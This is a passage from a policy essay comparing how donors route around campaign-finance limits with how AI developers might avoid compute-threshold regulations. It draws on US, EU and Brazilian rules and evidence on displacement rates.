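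Not every developer needs the best model. Heim and Pilz point out that software for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, after which further improvement hardly mattered. But a developer whose customers are content with a small model would not have crossed the threshold anyway, so the threshold does not push that developer toward another route.

### When the actor loses and the public does too

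The argument from choice concerns what the actor loses, but the public may lose too. Before the 2000 Republican primary in South Carolina, a group called Republicans for Clean Air ran advertisements praising George W. Bush and attacking John McCain. Krasno and Sorauf recount that reporters learned only after the vote that the funders were the brothers Charles and Sam Wyly, one of whom was an authorised fundraiser for Bush. Even if the brothers would rather have given the money to the campaign, voters were less informed than they would have been had the money gone there. The case supports a limit only if the law also requires disclosure in the channel the money moves to, as the 2002 law tried to do for such advertisements.

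Compute thresholds can produce an even larger mismatch between what a developer gives up and what the public loses. A developer who planned a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations and stops at 9.9 × 10^25 gives up about a tenth of the planned compute and probably very little ability. Yet the public may lose all the reports that the California, New York and Illinois laws would have required for that model. As a remedy, Pistillo and colleagues mention monitoring computing use below the threshold for signs of evasion. Growth in compute also helps, since a developer who wants to keep up with the frontier can't stay below a fixed threshold for long.

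A deeper problem is that the second route may improve. The argument from choice compares A and B as they were when the actor chose, but small training runs keep getting better. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an article from the AI research group Epoch AI, reports that the compute needed for a given ability falls several-fold each year, and perhaps tenfold or more, though the estimates are very uncertain. If it falls threefold a year, a developer limited to 10^25 operations will need about two years to match what once took 10^26, and if it falls tenfold, one year.

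Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with policy writers from Google DeepMind, illustrates Hooker's point that a count of training operations misses some improvements. It compares two OpenAI models on a set of difficult science questions. GPT-4o scored 48%. The reasoning model o1, which OpenAI probably built from GPT-4o with less than 10% more training compute, scored 77% when allowed to think for longer. The article still predicts that new frontier abilities will appear first among the biggest users of compute.

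The limit might even cause the improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that recent methods may favour large runs because developers have been building large runs. If compute stayed scarce, researchers might instead look for methods that suit small ones. This danger is greater with a cap that binds everyone than with a threshold, because a threshold lets developers who are willing to comply keep scaling, which leaves them little reason to redirect their research.

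The competition argument doesn't solve this problem, because a model's danger may depend on its absolute ability rather than its ability relative to competitors' models. A developer two years behind the leader may be losing customers and still have a model that could help someone build a weapon. Like LawAI, Heim and Koessler would update the threshold, and they would add other measures if compute became a worse guide to risk. But lowering the threshold to cover more of these models would also cover more start-ups and universities.

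How much this matters depends on how much harm a missed case would do. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that training thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored computing clusters and models below the threshold remain safe. That standard suits a treaty meant to prevent anyone from building a catastrophically dangerous model, since one missed model could defeat its purpose. A reporting law can miss more models and still be useful, because each report adds to what the government knows about a model.

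## The view that rules should follow the actor and the activity

Some people expect a lot of displacement but still favour regulation. They blame the displacement on rules that target one form of an activity, such as a gift to a candidate or a single large training run. They think lawmakers should either choose where the activity goes or attach duties to whoever carries it out.

### Canals instead of dams

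In *Campaign Finance and Political Polarization*, the political scientists La Raja and Schaffner (2015) say reformers should choose where money goes and think of their task as "building canals, not dams." They accept most of the hydraulic view, and argue that limits on US parties have sent money to super PACs and ideological groups without shrinking the total much.

Their plan would set high limits, or none, on gifts to parties, and let parties support their own candidates without restriction. A party might supply half of a campaign's money. Parties would also receive public money, for example through vouchers worth $50 to $100 per voter, which would go to a party unless the voter picks someone else.

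The plan keeps modest limits on gifts to candidates, because La Raja and Schaffner expect donors who reach those limits to give to the party instead. It therefore depends on displacement, and would not work as they intend if donors kept their money.

They prefer parties because a party mainly wants to win elections, so it funds moderates in close districts, while ideological donors back purists. They support this by comparing states that limit parties with states that do not. Parties also report their finances in detail to the FEC, and voters know what a party is, whereas few could say who is behind a group called Citizens for a Working America. The plan is meant to move money to where each dollar does less harm, the reverse of the shift Issacharoff and Karlan feared.

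Parties could become conduits if a donor gave a party $1 million knowing that it would spend the money on one candidate. La Raja and Schaffner would handle this by enforcing the ban on earmarking and by building parties into organisations with professional staff and priorities of their own. They argue that adding further limits leads to a game of "whack-a-mole." The 2002 law capped soft money gifts to state parties at $10,000 to stop federal candidates from benefiting, and they believe the cap also badly damaged the parties' work in state elections.

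The earmarking rule is a weak safeguard. As Ansari notes, the Supreme Court said in 2001 that the rule "would reach only the most clumsy attempts" to pass money through a party, and deadlock at the FEC has hampered enforcement. More has depended on the rule since June 2026, when the Court struck down the cap on coordinated party spending. A party with its own priorities is a better defence, but mainly against a donor who wants to buy influence over one candidate. Someone who gives $1 million to a party may gain influence over its leaders, on whom many candidates depend. Disclosure lets voters see that influence but does not reduce it.

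### Regulating the company instead of the model

AI developers have no equivalent of a political party that lawmakers could steer them into. But lawmakers can attach duties to the developer, so that they still apply in full when the developer moves work from one model to another.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. Ball, the critic of compute thresholds, later joined the White House science office. Their sample law would cover any developer that "has spent more than $1 billion in the prior calendar year" on research and development for general AI models, or plans to spend that much in the current year. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

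The two-channel example shows why this could reduce displacement. Suppose compliance costs the actor 15 of its 100 units, and the duties apply once it spends more than 25 on channel a. The actor has influence of 119 if it stays at 25 and 118 if it complies, so it stays at 25 and moves money into b. If the duties instead apply once its total spending on a and b exceeds 50, moving money between the channels no longer avoids them. The actor would have to halve its spending, which would cut its influence to 91, so it complies.

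Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. A failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight, so US law regulates many banks as companies. A drug, by contrast, usually stays the same after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product. Like a bank, an AI developer can create risks that do not belong to any single model, for instance by failing to guard a valuable algorithm from foreign spies or to vet its staff. It may also run dozens of small models together, none of which would cross a compute threshold.

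Their approach also avoids some hard questions of definition. A law based on training compute must specify, for example, whether failed runs count and what makes a model new. States might define these differently, and developers could exploit the definitions to stay just below the compute threshold. Under an entity-based law, a covered company could instead report regularly on any dangerous abilities it had found in any of its models.

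A law could instead apply to models with dangerous abilities, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that developers would then have a reason not to look for those abilities.

### How existing laws follow the activity

California combines a test for the model with a test for the company. Its threshold of 10^26 operations covers the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies" to an earlier model. If a developer stops the main run at 9.5 × 10^25 operations and later uses 8 × 10^24 on fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts an existing model, the total of 1.03 × 10^26 crosses the threshold.

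New York and Illinois use the same revenue test, which covers a developer that "together with its affiliates collectively had annual gross revenues in excess of" $500 million in the previous calendar year.

A revenue test can give very different results from the spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest. A start-up that raises $2 billion from investors, spends most of it on research and sells nothing would easily meet their test. But under the three state laws, it would escape the heaviest duties no matter how large a model it trained.

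The EU instead applies its rules to a model throughout its life. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a provider does to a model after the main training run starts as part of the same model. A provider therefore cannot restart the compute count by giving a fine-tuned version a new name.

The guidelines also require providers to count the compute they use to generate private synthetic data, including samples they discard, and the compute used to create any other models whose weights they merge into their own. Providers may leave out the compute for safety tests, failed experiments and training a larger model that they distil into a smaller one. Estimates need only be accurate to within 30%, so a provider could in good faith report 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took 1.17 × 10^25, which is above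 the EU's threshold.

Under a different rule, a company that modifies another's model becomes a provider, with a provider's duties, if its own training compute is "greater than a third of the training compute of the original model." If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the European Commission (2025) substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP when the original model poses systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 otherwise.

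The one-third figure is only an indication of whether the modification causes "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk." The guidelines do not bind the courts, though the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

Two further powers help the Commission respond when the threshold fails to keep up with developers or technology. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the wording after the July 2026 amendments. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those of a model with high-impact capabilities. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It also "shall adopt delegated acts" to change the threshold "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art." A delegated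 act is a measure the Commission can adopt without a new law.

The Commission has been slow to use the second power. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and that the Commission would brief governments that September. Drawing on an account of an internal note, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed the review of the threshold among the year's priorities, and work on the criteria for systemic risk among the items the Commission had "de-prioritised." The July amendments left the threshold at 10^25, and the Commission does not appear to have changed it since.

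*Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the European Commission's research centre, recommends a threshold that covers only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Dozens of models are now near or above 10^25 FLOP, so following this advice would mean raising the Act's threshold.

Raising the threshold as the most advanced models improve keeps the regulator's workload manageable, but it also exempts older models from the rules even though they are as dangerous as before. The Commission's guidelines already allow this, since they define high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models of the day. This approach suits concerns about unfamiliar new abilities better than concerns about weapons.

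### A company fine-tunes someone else's model

Suppose a developer has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both the EU and California thresholds. Another company then fine-tunes the model and sells the result in both places. The second company's duties depend on how much compute it uses for fine-tuning.

| Who fine-tunes, and with how much compute | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
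| The original developer, 3 × 10^24 | Same model, so its duties continue | Compute adds to its total, and its duties continue |
| Another company, 3 × 10^24 (1.5% of the original) | Not a provider of the model | Probably not a frontier developer |
| Another company, 8 × 10^25 (40%) | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Probably not a frontier developer |
| Another company, 1.2 × 10^26 (60%) | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Frontier developer, with the heaviest duties if revenue exceeds $500 million |

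The "probably" is there because California's definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that a person "has used, or intends to use." The natural reading is that compute someone else used on the original model does not count toward a company's total.

In the EU, a company that passes the one-third threshold when modifying such a model must notify the European Commission and take on all the duties for systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. However, it only has to document the modification. The Commission expects modifiers to become providers "only in exceptional circumstances," and few companies could pay for 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of the original compute, to adapt someone else's model.

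Whether a company counts as a provider can also depend on what it knows about the original model. A company that spends 5 × 10^24 FLOP is far below the one-third threshold if it knows how much compute the original model took. If it does not know and cannot make an estimate, the substitute threshold of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP applies, and the same work makes it a provider. Developers who publish their compute figures can therefore help their customers avoid being classed as providers.

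The outcome may also depend on who controls the weights. If the company fine-tunes through the original developer's online service and never holds the weights, the Commission may treat the original developer as the one who modified the model.

These rules are much better at catching modifications that use a lot of compute than those that make a model much more capable. OpenAI probably used less than 10% more training compute to get from GPT-4o to o1. An outside company that made the same improvement with that much compute would have stayed well below the one-third threshold.

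The rules also leave a gap just under each threshold. If one company trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP and an unrelated company trains it further with 8 × 10^24, California's rule probably covers neither of them, although it would cover a single developer who did both. The EU has the same gap at a tenth of the scale, but the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold.

### Small developers and split companies

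Rules that follow large companies can miss small ones with dangerous models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could track the frontier while progress came mainly from scale, because scaling takes huge amounts of scarce computing power and energy. If better methods replace scale as the main source of progress, a company that spends modestly might produce a model that matters.

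Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach might then cover too little. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate dangerous models well behind the frontier. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and they argue that the largest developers would still need oversight because they will meet new risks first. This argument for oversight is a good reason to have an entity-based rule, but it does little to justify relying on that rule alone.

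California's heaviest duties apply only to developers above both 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, so a developer can escape them by falling below either figure. Lawmakers could make escape much harder by covering any company above either figure, but the law would then also cover large companies that do little AI research and start-ups with no income to pay for compliance.

A large developer might also split itself up to stay below a spending or revenue threshold. For example, a developer that spends $1.6 billion on research could become two companies that spend $800 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that a sham split would be easy to spot. California applies the same idea to revenue with the phrase "together with its affiliates".

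A genuine separation is harder to prevent but less worrying. If the developer sells half of itself to new owners, it avoids the duties but loses control of half its researchers and computing power, which is much of the power the duties were meant to oversee. The intermediate case, in which two companies have different owners but share research and chips under contract, is more troublesome. Whether a law treats them as one company depends on how it defines control.

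### Official discretion

A regulator who can designate models below the threshold can respond to avoidance that nobody foresaw. The same power makes it harder for a developer to know its duties in advance, and an official could use it to favour one company over another. Discretion may already play a large part in US policy. ARI, an advocacy group that wants federal AI legislation, writes in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on "unspecified criteria."

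The EU's power is narrower. The law lists criteria for designation, the duties begin only when the Commission informs the provider, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses how US courts have become less willing to let agencies read broad powers into vague laws. A US agency that wanted to move a threshold or designate a model would therefore need clear authority from Congress.

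In practice, the EU may use its discretion too little. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. Those staff also have to find out which models below the threshold deserve attention, and most of their information comes from developers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urge the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about compute.

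### Limits that protect other limits

Each rule against avoidance creates a new boundary that people can also avoid. Suppose three unrelated companies modify a model one after another, each using 30% as much compute as went into the version it received. The final model has used 2.2 times as much compute as the original, but no company has passed the one-third threshold.

The EU's rules for counting compute create another way to stay under the threshold. Providers may leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, so a developer close to the threshold could lower its count by publishing its synthetic data. But this would also give the data to its rivals, which makes it unattractive for any developer whose data is valuable.

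The Supreme Court considered layered limits like these in *McCutcheon v. FEC* (2014), which concerned the cap on a donor's total gifts. The cap existed partly to stop donors from getting around the limit on gifts to each candidate by sending money through many committees. Shaun McCutcheon, an Alabama businessman, had given to 16 candidates and wanted to give $1,776 to each of 12 more. Each gift would have been within the limit for a single candidate, but together they would have exceeded the cap.

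The Court struck down the cap by five votes to four. Chief Justice Roberts criticised a "prophylaxis-upon-prophylaxis approach," in which one preventive rule exists to protect another. He wrote that other rules already covered the most likely forms of evasion, and that Congress could tighten the rules on earmarking or on transfers between committees. A cap on total giving also restricted many donors who were not evading anything.

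In dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer described how evasion might work. Party supporters set up 200 political action committees, and ten rich donors each give $10,000 to every committee over two years, for a total of $20 million. Each committee then gives $10,000 to each of the party's ten most endangered candidates, so each candidate receives $2 million.

Roberts doubted that donors would bother with such schemes, since they could already spend unlimited sums on independent advertisements. His reply makes sense if an advertisement serves donors as well as a gift to the candidate. But Krasno and Sorauf's evidence suggests that donors value a candidate's gratitude, which Breyer's scheme offers them and independent spending does not.

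The ruling rests on the First Amendment's protection of political giving, so it does not set the standard for AI rules in general. But its concern about layers of rules applies to AI too. Training compute is a rough proxy for danger, and a rule about modifications exists largely to protect the compute threshold. A further rule written to catch the chain of three companies would be even less directly tied to harm, and would probably burden many companies that were only adapting a model for their customers.

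Ansari defends preventive rules by arguing that evasion is hard to trace and that regulators rarely have good evidence of it in time. In 2003, the Supreme Court accepted Congress's prediction that donors would turn to local parties once the national parties could no longer take soft money. There was little evidence that donors had used local parties that way before, but requiring proof would have let them move their money before a rule could stop them.

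The EU could deal with the chain without writing another layer of rules. Because the one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission could decide that one of the three companies had changed the model significantly and treat that company as a provider. This would avoid burdening every small modifier, but it would work only if the Commission's staff noticed the chain, and companies near the one-third figure would be less certain whether they counted as providers.

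## How much campaign money reappears elsewhere

Calculating a displacement rate requires knowing how much money a limit kept out of the restricted channel and how much reappeared elsewhere. Studies of campaign money rarely measure both. A researcher may count the new lobby groups in a state, or the advertisements that outsiders bought, without knowing how much money the limit blocked. The 2002 ban on soft money is the best exception, because researchers can compare what the parties raised before the ban with what independent groups raised after it.

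### Soft money and the 527 groups

After the ban, individuals, companies and unions could still give unlimited amounts to 527 groups, political organisations named after the section of the tax code that covers them. These groups could not coordinate with candidates or parties.

Steve Weissman and Ruth Hassan of the Campaign Finance Institute, a research group, compared fundraising for the 2002 and 2004 federal elections. Public Citizen's *The Last Major “Soft Money” Loophole* reprints their figures. National and state parties raised an estimated $591 million in soft money for 2002 and none for 2004. The 527 groups raised $151 million for 2002 and $405 million for 2004. Their $254 million increase gives a displacement rate of 254 ÷ 591, or 0.43. Unlimited money fell by about $337 million overall.

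The estimate depends heavily on which years and groups it includes. *Soft Money in the 2006 Election and the Outlook for 2008* (Weissman and Ryan, 2007) later put the 527 groups' receipts at $424 million for 2004 and $114 million for 2002. Its 2002 figure is $37 million lower than the earlier one, probably because it leaves out committees run by members of Congress, which could also take soft money until the ban. If so, the $37 million should be counted as restricted money, and the rate rises to about 0.49.

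A bigger problem with comparing 2002 to 2004 is that only 2004 was a presidential election year. Weissman and Ryan compared two midterm elections, 2002 and 2006, and found that fundraising by 527 groups had barely grown, from $114 million to $117 million, while their spending rose from $125 million to $143 million.

| Comparison | Fall in restricted money | Rise elsewhere | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
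| 2002 to 2004, 527 groups | $591m | $254m | 0.43 |
| 2002 to 2004, with the later totals | $628m | $310m | 0.49 |
| 2002 to 2006, spending by 527 groups | $591m | $18m | 0.03 |
| 2002 to 2006, adding all known spending by other nonprofits | $591m | $108m | 0.18 |

The last row includes about $90 million that Weissman and Ryan traced to unions, trade associations and "social welfare" organisations in 2006. These nonprofits disclose little about their money, so the true figure was higher. But the row counts all $90 million as a response to the ban, although some of these organisations had been active in elections before it.

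None of these rates is based on a proper estimate of what would have happened without the ban. Soft money had been growing quickly, and 527 groups would probably have raised more in a presidential year anyway. If, without the ban, the parties would have raised $700 million in soft money for 2004 and the 527 groups $250 million, then the ban added $155 million to the 527 groups and removed $700 million from the parties, a rate of 0.22.

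Democrats also had a reason specific to the 2004 race to use these groups. Weissman and Ryan explain that the Democratic nominee was expected to accept public funding for the primaries, which came with a low spending limit, while George W. Bush had declined it. Democratic operatives wanted outside groups to make up the difference. Some of the money that the soft money ban appears to have displaced may therefore have gone to these groups because of that spending limit.

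A rate of 0.43 is probably too high for the 527 groups in 2004, although undisclosed spending by other nonprofits could offset part of the error. Judging by the midterm figures, most of the lost soft money probably did not reappear in 2006, unless these nonprofits spent several times what Weissman and Ryan could find.

Some of the money moved again when regulators tightened the rules on 527 groups. In 2004 the FEC decided that gifts could count as contributions under federal law if a group had asked for them to support or oppose a named candidate. The following year it sued the Club for Growth, a conservative group. The Club then replaced its 527 organisation with a social welfare organisation, a type that does not have to name most of its donors. Anyone tracking only 527 groups would have recorded this as a fall in activity.

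### The parties found other donors

The national parties recovered quickly. Public Citizen, using FEC data, reports that their regulated receipts rose from $533 million for 2002 to $1,243 million for 2004. This $710 million increase exceeded the $496 million in soft money that the national committees had lost. Pew Charitable Trusts' *New Campaign Finance Law (BCRA) Pushed Parties, Candidates To Raise Dramatically More* (2005) presents the result as rebutting widespread claims that the law would destroy the parties.

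Dividing one figure by the other gives a rate of 1.43, but this is a poor measure of displacement because the 2002 law also raised the limits on regulated gifts and the parties reached about 3 million additional donors. The rate therefore includes new money, such as a $50 gift to the Democrats from a retired teacher who disliked Bush, as well as any redirected soft money.

The presidential race also explains much of the growth. Receipts at the Democratic and Republican National Committees, which support the presidential candidates, rose from $446 million, including soft money, to $797 million. But the four committees that support House and Senate candidates raised 23% less in total than before. Their regulated receipts rose by $151 million, which replaced only about half of the $288 million in soft money they lost.

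Krasno and Sorauf's prediction that the ban would push parties toward small donors therefore looks partly right. The ban replaced a few large cheques with many smaller ones, which may matter little to a party if the total is the same, but a company that used to write the large cheques gains nothing from the party's new income.

### Which donors moved

Corporations that had been large soft money donors generally did not give heavily to 527 groups, according to a Brookings (2016) chapter on the 2004 election. *Post Election Analysis of 527s Dispels Myths, Shows Trends* (Center for Effective Government, 2005) reports that business gifts to the groups fell between 2002 and 2004, while gifts from labour unions nearly doubled. Individuals gave more than $250 million.

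A few of those individuals supplied most of the growth. Public Citizen reports that 52 people who gave at least $1 million each provided 44% of everything the 527 groups raised for 2004. The investor George Soros gave $24 million, and Peter Lewis, of the insurer Progressive, gave $22.5 million. For 2002, only two people gave $1 million or more.

The new route also helped Democrats much more than Republicans. Most of the growth in 527 groups came on the Democratic side, even though the two parties had raised almost the same amount in soft money for 2002.

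| | Soft money lost by the national party | Rise in allied 527 groups | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | $246m | $214m | 0.87 |
| Republicans | $250m | $40m | 0.16 |

Both sides faced the same ban, but Democrats had donors willing to use the alternative. A national average rate doesn't show this shift in relative strength. The Democrats' advantage was smaller than it looks in the table, though. Republican groups spent nearly three times as much as Democratic ones on broadcast advertisements in the last three weeks of the presidential race, and the Republican Party still raised more regulated money.

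A gift to a 527 group probably also bought less access than a gift to a party. Federal candidates and party officials could no longer ask for soft money, and Weissman and Hassan found no evidence that the people behind the groups had broken this rule. The Center for Effective Government's *Study Looks at Independent 527s in 2004 Election* quotes their view that many donors were promoting their ideologies rather than seeking favours. But Weissman and Hassan also noted that close associates of the parties had helped build the groups, and asked whether candidates who benefited would feel obliged to the donors.

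### Companies that reach the limit

Companies that did not put their money into 527 groups may have spent it on lobbying. Companies can lobby without a spending limit, using the same corporate funds that once supplied soft money.

A US company may not give its own money to a federal candidate, but it can run a political action committee (PAC) that collects contributions from its managers, employees and shareholders. The PAC may give a candidate at most $5,000 per election, or $10,000 for a primary and general election together. In *Spillovers from Regulating Corporate Campaign Contributions*, Fremeth, Richter and Schaufele (2018) asked whether large US firms whose PACs had reached that limit made more use of other channels of influence.

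They began with gifts by chief executives, using 6.8 million pairings of firms and candidates between 1992 and 2008. For each firm, they compared candidates who had received the maximum from its PAC with candidates who had received less or nothing, adjusting for each candidate's popularity with other firms' executives. When the PAC gave the maximum, the chief executive gave the candidate $123 more than when the PAC gave nothing. Most of this increase appeared right at the limit, which suggests that executives top up their companies' gifts, but only slightly.

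The lobbying result is much larger. In election cycles when a firm's PAC gave the maximum to at least one candidate, the firm spent about $549,000 more on lobbying than in other cycles. The statistical uncertainty is wide, from roughly $110,000 to $990,000. Fremeth and colleagues had to use each firm's total lobbying because lobbying reports do not show which politician a firm was trying to influence.

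They also found that lobbying rose abruptly at the $10,000 limit, by between $1.6 million and $3 million, depending on what they adjusted for. Without a limit, if firms whose largest gift was $9,000 lobbied slightly more than firms whose largest gift was $8,000, the researchers would expect that increase to continue smoothly past $10,000. They found no comparable change in research spending, advertising, dividends or acquisitions.

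These figures are too large to be a plausible response to the limit alone. The average firm with a PAC gave about $544,000 to all candidates combined in the 2008 cycle. A firm that redirected $549,000 from blocked gifts into lobbying would have wanted to roughly double its giving, with all the extra money going to candidates it had already given the maximum. If it had wanted to give another $10,000 to each of five candidates, a $549,000 rise in lobbying would imply a displacement rate of about 11 lobbying dollars per blocked dollar.

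A more likely explanation is that firms do more of everything when they have more at stake in Washington. A company facing a merger review or an important vote may hire lobbyists and also give the maximum to the chair of the relevant committee. Comparing each firm with itself over time controls for permanent differences in size, and comparing firms within an industry controls for events that affect all of them, but neither controls for a merger that concerns one firm in one election cycle.

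The jump in lobbying at the limit does not solve this problem, because firms that would have given $10,000, $20,000 or $50,000 all give exactly $10,000. The group at the limit therefore includes the firms that want to give the most. In an invented example, every firm spends $100 on lobbying for each dollar it would like to give its favourite candidate, and the limit has no effect on lobbying. A firm that wants to give $9,500 spends $950,000 on lobbying. If the firms at the limit want to give $30,000 on average, they spend an average of $3 million. Lobbying would jump by about $2 million at the limit, even though the limit had not moved any money into lobbying.

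Fremeth and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call their results "partial correlations," note that the limit on PAC gifts did not change during the period, and warn that firms can choose how much they give. Their comparison of firms with large and small PAC budgets suggests size alone does not explain the result, though total giving is a rough measure of how much a firm has at stake.

The soft money ban is a better test because it changed what firms could do. After the ban, the extra lobbying spending by firms at the PAC limit grew by about $539,000 per cycle. This is consistent with a shift from soft money to lobbying, but Fremeth and colleagues had lobbying data for only one election cycle before the ban. They also did not compare firms that had given large amounts of soft money with similar firms that had given none, a comparison that would show more directly where the money went.

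Lobbying may also depend on campaign gifts, if a gift helps a lobbyist get an appointment. A tighter limit on gifts could then reduce lobbying and make the displacement rate negative. The results of Fremeth and colleagues cannot rule this out, because firms that spend more on both activities would produce much the same pattern.

### Comparing American states

La Raja and Schaffner, who want more money to go through parties, used differences between state laws to study independent spending. In 20 states with fairly good disclosure, they compared that spending with total contributions to candidates.

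La Raja and Schaffner found very little independent spending in the states that did not limit party finances. In the 17 states that did, independent spending totaled about 17 cents for every dollar of contributions. Issue groups spent more than 6 cents, the Democratic Party just over 4, the Republican Party about 3.5, and unions and business groups around 2 each.

Parties accounted for more than 40% of the independent spending in the states that restricted them. A party that may give its candidate only $5,000 can still buy advertisements without consulting the candidate. The money is displaced, but it stays with the party instead of moving to the ideological groups that worry La Raja and Schaffner most.

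The comparison cannot show how much of the difference the limits caused. Only three or four of the 20 states left parties unrestricted, and La Raja and Schaffner did not adjust for other differences between the states. Arizona, Maine and Minnesota, where outside spending was especially high, gave candidates public money in return for limiting their spending. Such limits give outside groups a reason to spend even if parties are unrestricted. Close competition for control of a legislature also seemed to attract outside money, as in Colorado.

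The type and size of the limit also seem to matter. California and Ohio limited gifts to parties but not what parties could give to candidates, and both had little independent spending. Donors there could give a party roughly $65,000, so few would have needed another outlet. Grouping these states with those that impose tight limits makes it harder to see which rules push money into other channels.

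La Raja and Schaffner also cite research showing that US election spending has grown roughly in line with the economy, and they take this as a sign that laws redirect money without reducing it. This is weak evidence for a displacement rate near 1, because a law that cut spending by 15% could easily go unnoticed amid decades of growth.

### More groups, but not necessarily more money

Contribution limits can lead people to form new organisations even when no existing donor redirects money. *Political Contribution Caps and Lobby Formation* (Drazen, Limão and Stratmann, 2004) attributes this to bargaining. A politician might demand $5,000 for a favour, but if the law caps gifts at $2,000, a lobby group can truthfully say it cannot pay more. The politician may still grant a slightly smaller favour for $2,000. Lobbying then becomes a better deal, so interests that had not thought it worth the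 cost may start a group.

A very low cap has the opposite effect, because a gift of $50 buys too little to justify forming a group. The argument also holds only if both sides have some bargaining power. If a group already pays the lowest price the politician will accept, a cap cannot get the group a better deal.

Because states adopted caps at different times, Drazen and colleagues could test the theory by comparing the 19 states that changed their laws between 1986 and 2000 with the other 31. They found that a cap on PAC gifts raised the number of PACs by about 7–8%, which means five or six more in an average state with 72 PACs.

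The effect depended on the size of the cap, as the theory predicts. Drazen and colleagues estimated that a cap below about $673 would reduce the number of PACs and a higher one would increase it. Of the 36 states that had ever had a cap, only four set it below that level. The exact turning point is uncertain, though, because the estimated effects for caps below the median of $2,000 were too small to distinguish from zero.

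They also found that states that prohibited direct gifts from corporations or unions had about 7% more PACs. In their model, this happens because politicians need PAC money more when they lose other sources. Companies that could no longer give directly might also have set up PACs instead, which would be ordinary displacement.

An existing group might split in two so that each half could give the maximum. Drazen and colleagues checked for this by counting the organisations that sponsored PACs instead of the PACs, and found a similar increase. Another weakness is that they lacked good records of PACs in state elections, so they counted PACs based in each state that gave to federal candidates. In six states where they could compare the two, the numbers were closely but not perfectly related.

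The number of groups can easily rise while total giving falls, so it is a poor measure of how much money survives a cap. Suppose 100 groups each give $5,000, and a cap of $2,000 leads eight new groups to form. All 108 now give the maximum. The original groups give $300,000 less and the new ones add $16,000, so the displacement rate is about 0.05 and total giving falls by 57%. The new groups could still matter if they represent interests that politicians had previously ignored, or if they want the same favours as everyone else and make those favours cheaper.

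### Spending limits in Brazil

Brazil provides a cleaner experiment than the American states because its law accidentally gave similar towns different spending limits. In 2015, during a major corruption scandal, Brazil's Supreme Court banned corporate donations and Congress capped candidates' spending. *Money and Politics* (Avis, Ferraz and colleagues, 2017) studies the effects on the 2016 mayoral elections.

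The cap in each municipality was the higher of R$100,000 and 70% of the most any candidate had spent there in 2012. These two amounts were equal where the 2012 maximum was about R$142,857. But the government adjusted them for inflation over different periods, so municipalities just below that point had a cap of about R$108,000, and those just above it had a cap of about R$134,000. Candidates in 2012 could not have known that their spending would later determine the cap, so municipalities close to that point should otherwise have been alike.

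A cap about 25% higher raised the top candidate's spending by 12% and average spending by about 10%. Where the cap was lower, many candidates reported spending almost exactly the maximum. Yet total spending by all candidates was only about 4% higher under the higher cap, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

Each candidate spent less under the lower cap, but total spending changed little, partly because more people ran. A typical town had about three candidates for mayor, and the lower cap increased that number by about 9%.

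The lower cap reduced the share of eligible mayors who won re-election by 11 percentage points, a large effect against a baseline rate of 23%, but one that total spending does not reveal. Incumbents spent about R$10,300 more under the higher cap than under the lower one, while their challengers' combined spending hardly changed. Much of the money that the lower cap took from the strongest candidates seems to have reappeared in the campaigns of additional rivals, so incumbents lost their advantage.

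Candidates were also richer under the higher cap. Their average declared wealth was about 40% higher, and roughly three-quarters of the extra money they raised came from their own pockets. In a later version of the study, Avis, Ferraz and colleagues (2022) found no significant short-run improvement in education or health under stricter limits, so the caps had a clearer effect on who held office than on these outcomes.

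The corporate ban is harder to assess because it applied everywhere at once. In 2012, candidates received an average of 16% of their money from companies and 25% from themselves. In 2016, they supplied 40% themselves. Candidates' own money did not necessarily replace nearly all the corporate money, because their share could rise even if they gave no more than before. For example, if a campaign shrank from R$100,000 to R$60,000, a self-financed share of 40% would be R$24,000, slightly less than the R$25,000 the candidate had paid before.

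These figures cover only reported money. Brazilian candidates must put every donation through one bank account and publish each transaction. Those who misreport can be removed from office, banned from running for eight years or prosecuted. But the scandal that led to the reform showed that politicians from several parties had diverted enormous sums of public money to their campaigns, so some of the bunching could reflect hidden spending.

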